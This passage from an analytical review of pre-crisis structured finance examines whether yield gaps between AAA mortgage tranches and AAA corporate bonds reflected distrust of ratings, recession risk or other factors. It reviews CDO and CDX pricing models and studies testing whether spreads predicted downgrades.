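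The comparison is also weak on the corporate side, because very few companies had a AAA rating. Perraudin and Van Landschoot, in *How Risky are Structured Exposures Compared with Corporate Bonds?*, took their sample from Merrill Lynch's US bond indices. One of their calculations used 417 to 649 AAA structured tranches in each year from 1997 to 2002, but only 11 to 21 AAA corporate bonds.

There were so few AAA corporate bonds that their average depended heavily on a handful of companies. Their scarcity may also have raised their prices, and so lowered their yields, if some investors wanted them in order to diversify across types of borrowers. Mortgage bonds would then have paid more even if everyone trusted their ratings completely.

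### What researchers had found before the crash

Two studies are especially useful because they predate the crisis, so hindsight about the ratings could not have influenced them. Firla-Cuchra observed that AAA structured bonds generally paid more than AAA corporate bonds, but he warned that the levels were hard to compare because agencies rated the two using very different methods. He was mainly interested in what explained the spreads on structured bonds.

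Firla-Cuchra grouped the tranches by whole letter grade, with a separate category for unrated ones. These categories alone accounted for 72% of the variation in spreads among floating-rate tranches and 78% among fixed-rate ones. Interest rates, expected life, seniority and tranche size together accounted for only about 30%. Adding plus and minus grades barely improved the fit. He saw these results as some evidence that certain investors based their prices almost entirely on ratings.

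The 72% figure is weaker evidence that investors relied on ratings than it seems. It covers tranches ranging from AAA, with spreads of about 30 basis points, to BB, with spreads above 400, and any sensible measure of risk would explain much of a range that wide. We can learn little from it about differences of 10 or 20 basis points among AAA bonds. Investors who analyzed every loan themselves and broadly agreed with the agencies would also have produced a close fit between ratings and spreads.

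Firla-Cuchra's other results show that investors looked beyond the rating. Among floating-rate tranches with similar ratings and other features, CDOs paid 42 basis points more than bonds backed by the debts of governments and public agencies. Bonds backed by commercial property loans paid 16 basis points more, and those backed by home loans paid 5 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

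He also found that tranches paid about 25 basis points less in countries where bankruptcy law let secured lenders seize assets without delay. Rating agencies said they already took lenders' legal rights into account. If investors had thought the agencies did this adequately, the law should have made no further difference to spreads, so Firla-Cuchra suggested that investors and agencies disagreed about some risks. But other measures of lenders' rights had no clear effect, and he suspected that another difference between countries, such as tax, might be involved.

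Perraudin and Van Landschoot compared risk instead of yields. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators, had proposed that banks hold considerably more capital against structured bonds than against ordinary bonds or loans with the same rating, and some bankers objected. To test whether structured bonds were riskier, Perraudin and Van Landschoot measured how much the weekly returns on fixed-rate American bonds varied between 1997 and 2003. Their structured bonds were backed by home equity loans, credit card debt, car loans and factory-built homes, among other things.

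| Rating | Volatility of structured bonds (% a year) | Volatility of corporate bonds (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.36 | 5.90 |
| AA | 5.80 | 4.76 |
| A | 5.45 | 6.73 |
| BBB | 15.45 | 8.21 |

AAA structured bonds were much less volatile than AAA corporate bonds, while BBB structured bonds were nearly twice as volatile as BBB corporate bonds. The AAA corporate figure is high partly because of 2003, when the number of bonds jumped to 64 and their volatility more than doubled. Without that year, it falls to 4.8%, still twice the figure for AAA structured bonds. AAA structured bonds were also less volatile than AAA corporate bonds when Perraudin and Van Landschoot combined bonds into indices, which averages out most of the risk specific to a single bond.

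An investor who judged risk by past price swings would therefore have asked for a lower yield on AAA structured bonds than on AAA corporate bonds. If the structured bonds yielded more anyway, investors must have wanted compensation for something that past volatility didn't capture. But volatility is an imperfect guide to credit risk, because bond prices also move with interest rates. AAA structured bonds may have been steadier partly because borrowers repaid the underlying loans early, which shortened the bonds' effective lives.

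The volatility of bonds backed by loans on factory-built homes rose from 2.6% in 1997 to 25.6% in 2003, after dealers had built up too much stock and lenders had sold off repossessed homes. No single sector of the corporate bond market had a comparable collapse. The AAA structured bonds were largely unharmed, but Perraudin and Van Landschoot cautioned that a larger shock might have destabilized the higher-rated tranches too. A buyer who agreed could have trusted the agencies' default estimates and still wanted extra yield for the risk of a sudden collapse.

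### What a yield gap proves

Where AAA structured bonds yielded more than well-matched AAA corporate bonds, buyers did not treat the two as identical. This rules out the crudest form of blind reliance, in which investors considered only the rating, but the difference in yield doesn't show why they demanded more.

The largest gap in the New Century comparison is 34 basis points. Expected loss would account for almost all of it if buyers saw a 10% chance that the tranche deserved a CCC. But the gap is also close to the combined effect of the differences in tranche size and expected life found among European AAA bonds, so buyers could have reached the same price without doubting the rating at all.

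Spreads on similarly rated bonds can differ even when everyone agrees that the ratings are correct. In *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, Wojtowicz calculated fair spreads with the market's standard pricing model and found that they were much higher for CDO tranches than for similarly rated corporate bonds.

Finding no yield gap would be just as inconclusive. Banks that could hold less capital against AAA commercial mortgage bonds had a reason to accept lower yields on them, whatever they thought of the ratings. If their demand lowered yields by 20 basis points while doubts about the ratings raised them by 20, a comparison with corporate bonds would show no difference.

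## Separating distrust of ratings from payment for recession risk

Because senior tranches tend to fail in severe downturns, a AAA tranche should yield more than a AAA corporate bond even when both ratings are correct. It is hard to say how much of the yield gap this recession risk explains, because estimates of the fair spread for some securities differ by a factor of about five.

### Why pooling concentrates losses in bad times

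A company can go bankrupt in a boom because its main product flops or a manager commits fraud. In a pool of a hundred companies, a few such failures are almost certain, and the junior tranche absorbs the losses. The senior tranche loses money only when many companies fail together, which rarely happens outside a slump. Ratings don't account for whether losses tend to come in a slump.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose interest rates are zero and the economy can be in one of three conditions five years from now. The second row of the table gives the state price for each condition, which is today's price of a contract that pays $1 in that condition and nothing otherwise.

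| | Good times | Recession | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Price today of $1 in this condition | 71 cents | 25 cents | 4 cents |
| Share of companies that default | 0.5% | 2% | 22% |

The three prices add up to $1 because holding all three contracts guarantees $1. The slump contract has only a 1% chance of paying, but it costs four times its expected payout because people will pay extra for money that arrives when they are short of it.

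Take a corporate bond that pays $1 after five years, or nothing if the company defaults. Its overall chance of default is

(80% × 0.5%) + (19% × 2%) + (1% × 22%) = 1%.

To find what the risk of default takes off its price, replace the chances with the state prices:

(71 × 0.5%) + (25 × 2%) + (4 × 22%) = 1.7 cents.

The bond should therefore sell for 98.3 cents, which gives a spread of about 35 basis points a year. Expected loss accounts for 20 of these.

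A tranche backed by 1,000 such bonds could pay $1 unless more than 10% of them default. About 5 bonds default in good times, 20 in a recession and 220 in a slump, so the tranche defaults only in a slump. Its chance of default is 1%, the same as each bond's, and a rating agency would give it the same grade. But investors lose the whole dollar in a slump, and a dollar paid only in a slump costs 4 cents. The tranche should therefore sell for 96 cents and pay about 82 basis points a year, 47 more than the bond, even though nobody doubts either rating.

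If "slump" means that the stock market finishes below a certain level, this tranche has the same payoff as a digital call option on the market, which pays a fixed sum if the market finishes above that level and nothing if it finishes below. Securities with identical payoffs should have the same price, so we can use option prices to estimate what the tranche should cost.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford, who also wrote *The Economics of Structured Finance*, developed this argument in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009). They proved that if the chance of default stays constant, the fair price of such a tranche falls as the pool grows. If the pool in the example held only ten bonds, the tranche would survive a slump 32% of the time through luck, and it would sometimes fail in a recession. Its chance of default would be about 1.1%, slightly higher than before, but default risk would lower its price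 by only 3.2 cents instead of 4. A larger pool removes this luck and concentrates the tranche's failures in the slump.

They also proved that, among securities with the same chance of default, the digital call has the lowest fair price. An issuer whose customers look only at ratings can therefore profit most by selling them something close to a digital call, such as a senior tranche of a large pool.

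### How large the extra yield should be

Wojtowicz estimated the size of the effect for a hypothetical CDO, using the same models as rating agencies and traders. The CDO held 100 corporate bonds rated BBB−, each with a 10% chance of default over ten years. He designed one tranche to have the same chance of default and the same expected loss as the bonds, so it deserved the same rating. The fair spread was 112 basis points for the bonds and 321 for the tranche.

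Expected loss accounted for roughly 50 basis points in both cases, so the difference comes from the risk premium. Traders allow for risk by pricing a bond as if default were more likely than it is, and Wojtowicz doubled the probability of default from 10% to 20%. For a single bond, this roughly doubles the fair spread. The tranche bears only the losses between 9.90% and 14.75% of the pool. If half of the money in defaulted bonds is recovered, losses seldom reach that range when a tenth of the bonds default, but reach it far more often when a fifth do.

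The effect on AAA tranches depends on what is in the pool. The AAA tranche of this CDO had a fair spread of 2.5 basis points, compared with 0.2 for a bond with the same default risk. When Wojtowicz pooled the BBB− tranches of thirty such CDOs and divided them up again, the new AAA tranche had a fair spread of 72 basis points, compared with 0.8 for the equivalent bond. These figures double the chance of default, which is probably too small an adjustment for AAA bonds. Multiplying it by 16.8 instead, a ratio other researchers had estimated from market prices, raises the bonds' fair spreads to 1.9 and 7 basis points. The fair spread on the ordinary AAA tranche is then less than 1 basis point higher than its bond's, while the spread on the repooled one is about 65 higher.

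Ashcraft (2005) compared model spreads with market spreads in *How does tranching create economic value?*, a preliminary paper for a Bank for International Settlements committee. For a pool of bank loans rated BB and B, he calculated that a AAA tranche should pay a spread of less than 1 basis point and a BB tranche no more than about 112. In October 2004, AAA tranches of actual CDOs paid more than 30 basis points, and BB tranches paid between 600 and 775.

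Ashcraft attributed the shortfall to parts of the spread unrelated to credit risk. He doubted that illiquidity could explain all of the extra yield on structured bonds, because many asset-backed bonds traded more easily than corporate bonds and still paid more, and he suggested that complexity might play a part. But he took his default probabilities from the historical record and, unlike Wojtowicz, didn't raise them to allow for risk. His model therefore includes almost nothing for the timing of losses, so the 30 basis points it fails to explain must include the recession premium. The comparison shows that buyers of AAA tranches wanted much more than the expected loss implied by the rating, but it can't show how much of the rest was due to recession risk, illiquidity or doubt about the ratings.

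### Finding the fair spread from option prices

Coval and colleagues priced recession risk directly using the CDX, an index of credit default swaps on 125 American companies with investment-grade ratings. An investor who sells protection on the index receives a regular fee and pays out when companies in it default. Traders also bought and sold protection on tranches of the index. For example, someone who sells protection on the 7–10% tranche pays for losses beyond 7% of the index until they reach 10%, and so takes the same credit risk as an owner of a tranche with 7% subordination. The data run from September 2004 to September 2007.

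The calculation has three stages. In the first, the researchers found state prices for different levels of the stock market. An ordinary call option pays the amount by which the S&P 500 stock index exceeds a chosen level, the strike price. Someone who buys one call with a strike of 99 and one with a strike of 101, and sells two with a strike of 100, gets $1 if the index finishes at 100 and nothing if it finishes below 99 or above 101. The cost of this package is, in effect, the price of a dollar that arrives only if the market ends up near 100. When the strikes move ever closer together, the state price *q* at strike *K* becomes the second derivative of the call price *C*:

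*q*(*K*) = ∂²*C*/∂*K*².

Citigroup supplied quotes on five-year options with thirteen strikes, from 30% below the index's futures price to 30% above it. For deeper crashes, the researchers had to extrapolate from these quotes with a formula.

In the second stage, they modeled each company as defaulting if its assets were worth less than its debts after five years. The value of those assets depended partly on the stock market and partly on chance events specific to the company. The researchers chose the companies' debt levels and risks so that the model matched each day's market spread on the whole index, the average sensitivity of the companies' shares to the market, and an average correlation of 0.2 between pairs of shares.

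Finally, they simulated the 125 companies 10,000 times at each level of the stock market and worked out what each tranche would pay. The fair price of a tranche is then

the sum, over all market levels, of (average payoff at that level × state price of that level).

The model gave the 7–10% tranche a spread more than three times the market's, and the 10–15% tranche a spread four times the market's. Coval and colleagues concluded that an investor in a AAA tranche could have earned four to five times as much by taking a similar risk in the options market. The 0–3% tranche, which takes the first losses, paid more than the model predicted. This follows from the method, because the tranches together are worth as much as the index. If some are too expensive, others must be too cheap.

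The obvious weakness of this result is that it relies on crashes deeper than any the options covered. To check it, the researchers assumed the stock market could not fall by more than 60% in five years. The tranches between 3% and 15% still looked overpriced, but this check does not resolve the problem for the 15–30% tranche. The researchers also looked for a set of option prices that would make both the index and its tranches fairly priced, and found none. Within their model, either the tranches were mispriced or both stock options and corporate bonds were.

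### A yield above corporate bonds can still be too low

During these three years, the CDX tranches above the first-loss one paid about the same as corporate bonds with similar default risk, or slightly more. An investor who compared them with corporate bonds would have thought them good value, but Coval and colleagues thought they were poor value because they should be compared with a security that fails in the same conditions as the tranches.

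In the three-condition example, a tranche that paid 45 basis points would pay 10 more than the corporate bond but 37 less than the tranche's fair spread. Wojtowicz reports something similar for CDOs made from tranches of other CDOs. In a small sample from 2006, the AAA tranches of these CDOs often paid more than 50 basis points, while AAA corporate bonds paid less than 10. The fair spread for such a tranche in his model is 72 basis points.

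Buyers who demanded no extra yield over corporate bonds with the same rating were accepting too little, even if the ratings were perfect. Buyers who demanded some extra yield, but too little, didn't necessarily believe an inflated rating. They may have judged the chance of default correctly but overlooked that defaults would tend to come in recessions. Coval and colleagues also allow that some investors understood the risk but had to hold highly rated securities.

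### The dispute over the fair spread

Before the crisis, Collin-Dufresne (2007), in *Discussion of “Economic Catastrophe Bonds”*, raised objections to the first draft of *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*. Changing the formula used to extend option prices to deeper crashes could move a senior tranche's fair spread by 10 basis points out of 40. He also asked who was supposed to be making the mistake, since hedge funds could have bought protection on the overpriced senior tranches and sold it on the underpriced junior one. Insurance against crashes is expensive in most markets, so if the draft was right, senior CDX tranches would have been a unique chance to buy it cheaply.

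Collin-Dufresne added that if investors cared only about expected loss, spreads would have fallen to match it, but they contained large risk premiums. This objection is weaker against the published paper, which argues that investors priced tranches like corporate bonds with the same rating. Corporate spreads already include a risk premium, though a smaller one than a senior tranche should carry.

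Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) gave a fuller reply in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*. They also used stock options to price CDX tranches, but found much lower fair spreads for the senior tranches. Their model differs in many ways, but one assumption accounts for most of the disagreement.

Coval and colleagues fitted their model to the cost of insuring the index for five years. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also fitted theirs to the cost for one, two, three and four years. In a model where companies' values change only gradually, a healthy company almost never goes bankrupt within a year, so one year of insurance should have cost about 1 basis point, but it cost 14. To explain the difference, they added to their model a chance that a single company's value suddenly collapses for reasons specific to that company.

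The five-year cost of insurance fixes the total amount of default risk. If more of that risk comes from sudden, isolated collapses, less of it can come from a slump that hits every company. Isolated collapses largely average out across 125 companies, so the pool's losses become more predictable. In the model, the risk-adjusted average five-year loss was 2.8% of the pool. The standard deviation was 6.8% without sudden collapses and 2.7% with them. Including them therefore made losses big enough to reach the senior tranches much less likely.

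Sudden collapses also bring defaults forward. This matters most for the 0–3% tranche, whose holder earns the fee only on the part of the tranche not yet lost to defaults. One default typically cuts the fee by about 16%, so the holder needs a higher initial rate if defaults come early.

The table gives average spreads in basis points for September 2004 to September 2007. The last three columns come from versions of Collin-Dufresne and colleagues' model.

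| CDX tranche | Market | Coval and colleagues' model | No sudden collapses | With company collapses | With company collapses and a market crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 1,496 | 914 | 659 | 1,668 | 1,495 |
| 3–7% | 117 | 267 | 223 | 104 | 78 |
| 7–10% | 28 | 150 | 133 | 20 | 26 |
| 10–15% | 14 | 87 | 89 | 12 | 18 |
| 15–30% | 7 | 28 | 42 | 5 | 12 |

Without sudden company collapses, the newer model gives roughly the same answer as the old one, so its other refinements can't explain why its full results differ. When the model includes collapses, the fair spreads on the three most senior tranches in the table are slightly below the market spreads. This version is the most persuasive because it uses no tranche prices.

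The final column adds a small chance that the stock market loses 87% of its value. Option prices contain almost no information about a disaster of that size, so the researchers chose its probability to match the market spread on the 30–100% tranche. The model then fits the other tranches fairly well, but the test is less independent because it assumes one tranche's price is correct to judge the rest. Even with the added disaster risk, the 15–30% tranche paid 7 basis points, compared with 12 in the model.

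The reply is more convincing on CDX tranches, because a model that prices one-year insurance at a fourteenth of its actual cost of 14 basis points is leaving out something important about how companies fail. But the correction treats the whole one-year spread as compensation for default risk. If part of that spread compensated investors for something else, the corrected model has too many isolated collapses and its fair spreads for senior tranches are too low. The fit also worsened in the year from September 2007, when the 7–10% tranche paid 237 basis points and the full model predicted 106.

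Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found that the prices of tranches, stock options and the index were consistent with one another before the crisis, but they offer no opinion on whether the general level of prices was right. Investors in all three markets could have been too optimistic.

### How far the results apply to mortgage bonds

The argument applies to mortgages at least as well as to companies. A mortgage pool holds thousands of loans, so divorces and lost jobs average out even more completely than the troubles of 125 firms. The threat to the senior tranche is a nationwide fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues expected mortgage products to share the problem, but they left open how much of the later fall in their prices came from neglected recession risk and how much from errors about the chance of default.

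The estimates of a fair spread are much harder to transfer to mortgage securities. Stock option prices show what investors would pay to receive money in a stock market crash, but mortgage losses depend on house prices, which kept rising between 2000 and 2002 while American shares lost almost half their value. There was no comparable market in long-dated options on house prices. Researchers also could not easily repeat the step that decided the CDX dispute. It required knowing how much of the borrowers' risk was individual and how much was shared, but subprime loans had a short default history, mostly from years of rising house prices.

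The buyers also differed, since hedge funds and large banks traded CDX tranches, and dealers sent them quotes throughout the day for every tranche and most of the 125 companies. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues contrast this with the market for subprime CDOs, which many observers called opaque. Wojtowicz accepts that CDX tranches may have been fairly priced but thinks mispricing was likely where banks sold CDO tranches directly to pension funds and other institutions that relied on ratings. If professional traders had badly underpriced recession risk in the most transparent part of the market, mortgage investors would be unlikely to have done better. The traders probably priced it about right, but that is only weak evidence that buyers with less information did too.

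Spreads on swaps and bonds aren't directly comparable, because a bond buyer has to pay the full price in cash but someone selling protection through a swap puts up only a deposit. This may be one reason AAA tranches of ordinary CDOs paid more than 30 basis points in late 2004, while the 10–15% tranche of the CDX averaged 14 basis points over the following three years.

With those reservations, the corporate figures give a rough idea of what recession risk might explain. In the better-matched comparisons, the AAA tranches of the New Century subprime deal had spreads 10 to 34 basis points above those of AAA corporate bonds. These tranches had subordination of at least 20.65%, so their nearest equivalent in the CDX is the 15–30% tranche. Coval and colleagues' model gives that tranche a fair spread of 28 basis points, and Collin-Dufresne and colleagues' full model gives 12. Wojtowicz's AAA tranche,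 which is protected against the first 19.45% of losses, has a fair spread of 2.5 basis points. These are total spreads, so the extra spread over a AAA corporate bond would be smaller. Recession risk could explain most of the New Century gap on the highest estimate but hardly any on the lowest, which would leave illiquidity, early repayment or doubt about the rating to explain the rest.

CDOs built from mortgage bonds should have paid much more for recession risk, because each round of pooling removes more of the individual risk, so shared risk makes up more of what remains. In 2005 their AAA tranches paid about 30 basis points over LIBOR. If Wojtowicz's estimate of 72 basis points is close to right for them, a buyer who correctly trusted the rating could still have received less than half of the fair spread.

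## Testing whether yields predicted downgrades and losses

Structured-finance bonds differ from corporate bonds in many ways, so a gap between their yields is hard to interpret. Economists can avoid much of this problem by comparing mortgage bonds with one another. If two tranches have the same rating but one has a higher yield, buyers may have seen a risk that the rating missed, or they may have wanted compensation for something else, such as early repayment. The first explanation becomes more likely if the higher-yielding tranches usually have more downgrades and losses.

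Among American mortgage bonds rated below AAA, those with higher yields were more likely to be downgraded or suffer losses later. For AAA bonds, which made up about 90% of the market by value, the results conflict. There is also some evidence that buyers who looked beyond the rating still gave it too much weight.

### How the test works

Most researchers use a logit regression, which estimates how the odds of a downgrade depend on the spread. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. A simple version is

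ln(odds of a downgrade) = *a*ᵣ + *b* × spread + *c* × other features,

where *a*ᵣ is a separate constant for each rating *r*. These constants absorb the average differences between ratings, so *b* reflects only comparisons between bonds with the same rating. The other features usually include the bond's expected life and the year of sale.

If *b* is 0.02, each extra basis point multiplies the odds by *e*^0.02, an increase of about 2%. Ten extra basis points would raise a 20% chance of a downgrade to about 23%.

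A positive *b* means that buyers, taken together, ranked equally rated bonds better than chance, so they must have used information that wasn't in the rating. A negative *b* would mean that they accepted the lowest spreads on the bonds that turned out worst. A *b* close to zero could mean that buyers looked only at the rating, that they had other opinions that proved wrong, or that they had good opinions that the test can't detect because other things moved spreads more.

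That last possibility matters most for AAA bonds, because their spreads differ little. Suppose buyers' views on credit risk typically move a AAA spread by 2 basis points, while liquidity, early repayment and other features typically move it by 6. An ordinary linear regression would then estimate the effect of the spread at 2² / (2² + 6²), or one-tenth, of what it would be if spreads reflected only views on credit risk.

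Researchers can extend the test by adding facts buyers could have looked up, such as borrowers' credit scores. If these facts still predict downgrades after controlling for the spread, buyers left useful information out of the price.

The regression has to control for the year of sale because spreads were lowest when the bonds were getting worse. In one large European sample, spreads averaged 58 basis points in the boom from 2005 to mid-2007 and 79 before it, although the boom bonds were more likely to be downgraded. Without that control, low spreads could appear to predict downgrades and losses. Researchers also have to account for links between tranches of the same deal. These tranches depend on the same loans, and agencies often downgrade several of them together, so ten tranches from one deal provide much less evidence than ten from separate deals.

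Economists compared yields with ratings long before mortgage bonds became a large market. In a 1958 book, W. Braddock Hickman examined defaults on American corporate bonds between 1912 and 1943, as Fridson, Yavuz and colleagues (2019) recount in *Ratings Versus Spreads as Indicators of Price Risk*. He gave each bond a "market rating" equal to its extra yield over a AAA bond of the same maturity, and called the bond high-grade if this was below 100 basis points. The agencies' cutoff for high-grade bonds was between BBB and BB. Over the full life of the bonds, the agencies' cutoff separated good bonds from bad ones better than the market's did. Over the first year after issue, the results were inconclusive but slightly favored the market.

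Hickman compared yields with ratings as predictors, whereas the later studies hold the rating fixed and test whether yields add information. Yields can be less accurate than ratings overall and still add information, because investors may spot some of the agencies' mistakes.

### What yields predicted below AAA

Adelino ran the same-rating test on his American tranches. Spreads at issue predicted both downgrades and defaults, but not among AAA bonds, according to the summary in Deku, Kara and Semeyutin (2020), *The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles*. One possible explanation is that the buyers of junior tranches were experts and the buyers of AAA tranches were not. Another is that AAA buyers had less reason to study the loans, because they were well protected by the tranches below and most of what they could learn affected only those tranches.

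In their study of rating shopping, He and colleagues found that the power of yields to predict losses on tranches rated below AAA came from tranches with a single rating. Ratings explained less about losses on those tranches than on others. Deku and colleagues report that He's team also found that yields predicted losses on AAA tranches, though less strongly than on lower-rated ones, and that yields predicted losses better for bonds sold between 2004 and 2006 than for earlier ones.

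Losses are a better outcome to predict than downgrades, because a downgrade also depends on how closely an agency monitors the tranche. Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld (2015), in *Rating Agencies and Information Efficiency*, used monthly records on 154,600 American tranches and found that agencies put more effort into revising ratings when a tranche had more than one. A single-rated tranche could therefore keep a stale rating for longer, and a study that counted downgrades would treat that tranche as sound.

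The difference between losses and downgrades matters even more for AAA bonds, because a senior tranche can be downgraded several notches while an investor who holds it until repayment loses almost nothing. Adelino's AAA result is therefore weaker evidence of investors' ignorance than it seems, although investors who might have had to sell early should have cared about a downgrade.

Researchers have identified some of what buyers were responding to. In *Are Lemons Sold First?*, Adelino, Gerardi and Hartman-Glaser (2018) found that mortgages performed better when lenders had kept them longer before selling, probably because lenders sold their least favored loans first. Deals made up of mortgages held longer sold at lower yields, so buyers seem to have noticed the difference. The effect was strongest for Alt-A loans, which often had little documentation about the borrower. He and colleagues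 (2011) found that buyers also demanded higher yields from large issuers during the boom.

*Lemons and CDOs* (2012) uses a database of everything held by 528 CDOs issued from 2005 onward. The bonds in these CDOs performed much worse than comparable bonds. They had also paid higher spreads when they were first sold, so someone in the market had judged them to be weaker. CDO managers bought them anyway, perhaps because they wanted a higher yield at a given rating.

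These results don't show that buyers used all the available information. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft and colleagues compared deals with the same initial ratings. Deals performed worse if their loans looked riskier in a simple model based on information available at the time, or if many of the loans were poorly documented. The agencies had evidently given these facts too little weight. A buyer with the loan data and a basic statistical model could have improved on the rating, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this extra information yields already reflected.

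### The European evidence on AAA bonds

Deku and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about AAA bonds. They studied 4,203 floating-rate tranches sold at par in twelve Western European countries between 1999 and June 2007. Home loans backed about 80% of these tranches. They counted a tranche as downgraded if at least one of the three big agencies had cut its rating by the end of 2014.

For AAA tranches sold in the boom from 2005 to mid-2007, one extra basis point of spread raised the odds of a downgrade by 12.2%. For those sold earlier, it raised the odds by 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At the boom-era rate, ten extra basis points would multiply the odds by about 3.2 (1.122 to the tenth power), lifting the chance of a downgrade from the sample's AAA average of 35.2% to 63%. At the earlier rate, they would lift it only to 36%.

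(The paper describes its spread variable as a logarithm in one place, but the standard errors are far too small for that and fit a variable measured in basis points.)

Deku and colleagues conclude that spreads had more predictive power for AAA tranches than for lower-rated ones. This is true per basis point, since each extra basis point raised the odds by only about 3% for other investment-grade tranches in the boom. But a basis point is a much larger share of a AAA spread. The average spread was 18 basis points for AAA tranches and 105 for BBB, so a spread 10% above average means about 2 extra basis points for AAA and 10 for BBB. On the boom estimates, that raises the odds by about 23% for AAA and 40% for BBB. The AAA result is still striking, but it doesn't mean that AAA buyers were better judges of risk than other buyers.

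The result may or may not reflect investors' judgement of mortgage risk, depending on why the agencies downgraded these bonds. The table leaves out the plus and minus grades.

| Initial rating | Tranches | Average spread (bp) | Downgraded by end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1,578 | 18 | 35.2% |
| AA | 567 | 32 | 41.4% |
| A | 644 | 56 | 34.3% |
| BBB | 675 | 105 | 36.3% |
| BB | 173 | 316 | 57.8% |

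AAA tranches were downgraded about as often as BBB tranches. If bad mortgages had been the main cause, BBB tranches should have been downgraded much more often, because they absorb losses before AAA tranches do. The fact that AAA ratings can only go down explains part of this pattern, but the pattern looks more like the effect of shocks that hit every tranche of a deal at once.

The euro crisis was such a shock. From 2010 the agencies cut their ratings on Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, all of which are in the sample, and on many of their banks. They also limited how far a bond's rating could exceed that of its country's government. A mortgage deal relies on banks to hold its cash and to swap one kind of interest payment for another, so trouble at a bank can lead to a tranche being downgraded even when the homeowners are paying on time. Deku and colleagues count these downgrades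 with the rest. They also cite default rates for 2007 to 2010 of 0.95% for European structured bonds and 7.7% for American ones.

Their main regressions control for the year of sale but not for the country, so differences between countries could produce the entire AAA result. For example, every AAA tranche from one country might pay a spread of 16 basis points and 10% of them later lose their rating, while every AAA tranche from another pays 20 and 60% lose theirs. Buyers could not use the spread to decide which tranche to avoid within either country. Yet in the pooled data, the odds of losing the AAA rating would rise from 0.11 to 1.5 over four basis points, or by about 90% for each one. A much weaker version of this pattern would be enough to produce the 12.2% result.

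The euro crisis could also explain why spreads predicted downgrades only for bonds sold in the boom. The average tranche had an expected life of 5.5 years, so investors had got back most of their money on a typical 2001 tranche before the crisis began, but many 2006 tranches were still outstanding. If spreads happened to be higher in the countries that later got into trouble, they would predict downgrades only for bonds that were still outstanding when the crisis came. Controlling for the year of sale doesn't remove this problem, because it accounts for downgrades being more common among bonds sold in some years than in others, but not for a link between countries and downgrades that exists only for later bonds.

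A second version of the test partly answers this objection. Deku and colleagues counted a country as having a housing bubble in any year when its ratio of house prices to rents was at least 20% above its average. One extra basis point of spread raised the odds of a AAA downgrade by 13.0% for bonds sold in a bubble and 0.4% for others. Bonds from bubble years were no more likely to be downgraded on average, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the bubble countries all collapsed together. But several countries had bubbles and only some of them had a debt crisis, so spreads could still have reflected differences between countries rather than between bonds. The bubble measure also uses average ratios calculated with data up to 2016, which buyers in 2006 could not have seen.

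The European study would be stronger if its regression included a constant for each country or, better still, for each combination of country and year. Without them, it is decent evidence that spreads on AAA bonds contained some information beyond the rating, but weak evidence that AAA buyers were examining mortgages.

Even if country risk explains the result, buyers may have shown some foresight. A buyer who demanded a higher yield on a Spanish AAA tranche than on a Dutch one in 2006 was not treating all AAA ratings as equal. But that foresight was about Spain, and it is little evidence of whether an American investor could tell one pool of Californian loans from another.

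### Correlations implied by prices

In *Essays in Real Estate Finance and Behavioral Economics*, Echeverry Pérez (2017) studied American bonds by working out what each tranche's price implied about the correlation between defaults, rather than using the yield directly.

His model gives each loan the same probability of default, *PD*, and links the loans through one shared factor *s*, which stands for the state of the economy. Its values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the factor takes the value *s*, the share of loans that default in a large pool is

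Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*PD*) − √ρ × *s*) / √(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

In two hypothetical loan pools, every loan has a 10% chance of default, but the correlation between loans is 0.05 in the first pool and 0.2 in the second. If the economy does badly, with *s* = −2 (the chance of an outcome at least that bad is about one in 44), about 20% of the loans default in the first pool and about 33% in the second. If each default costs 60% of the loan, the pools lose 12% and 20%. A senior tranche with 15% subordination therefore loses money only in the second pool, although the average loan is equally risky in both.

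Echeverry Pérez estimated default and early repayment from loan records, then searched for the correlation that brought the model's price closest to the market price. For a AAA tranche, a high implied correlation means a low price and therefore pessimistic investors. He then tested whether the implied correlation predicted downgrades by December 2009 among tranches issued before June 2005.

Yields predicted downgrades and losses for tranches rated below AAA. For AAA tranches as a group, the estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which agrees with Adelino. But the AAA estimate was slightly larger than the one for lower ratings (0.30 compared with 0.27), and its standard error was about three times as large (0.20 compared with 0.06). The AAA data are therefore consistent with yields having no predictive power, and also with their having more than they did for lower-rated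 tranches.

The results change when the deals are grouped by how fully their loans were documented. Echeverry Pérez scored each loan from 0, for no documentation of the borrower's finances, to 1, for full documentation, and averaged the scores in each deal. The table covers only AAA tranches. An estimate in the last column is clearly different from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error.

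| Deal's documentation score | Change in odds of a downgrade for a $1 higher price | Effect of implied correlation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −3.5% | 1.02 (0.70) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −3.5% | 0.43 (0.60) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −3.4% | 1.65 (0.63) |
| 0.75 or more | −5.2% | 0.84 (0.32) |

Implied correlation predicted AAA downgrades in the two better-documented groups. Echeverry Pérez concludes that the uninformed investors were those who bought poorly documented deals, regardless of the tranche's rating. This is plausible, since investors can't analyze borrowers whose incomes are missing from the file. But the evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests, because the estimate for the worst-documented AAA tranches is larger than the one for the best-documented and is statistically insignificant only because it is imprecise.

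The middle column is harder to reconcile with Adelino's results. A higher price predicted fewer AAA downgrades in every group, and the estimates are all clearly different from zero. The likely explanation is that Echeverry Pérez used prices from the first recorded trade, which can include news that the original buyers didn't have. His price records begin in January 2004, so the first price for a tranche issued in 2001 could date from several years after the original sale. Even for newer tranches, he found that prices were close to par at issue but had spread out within two months.

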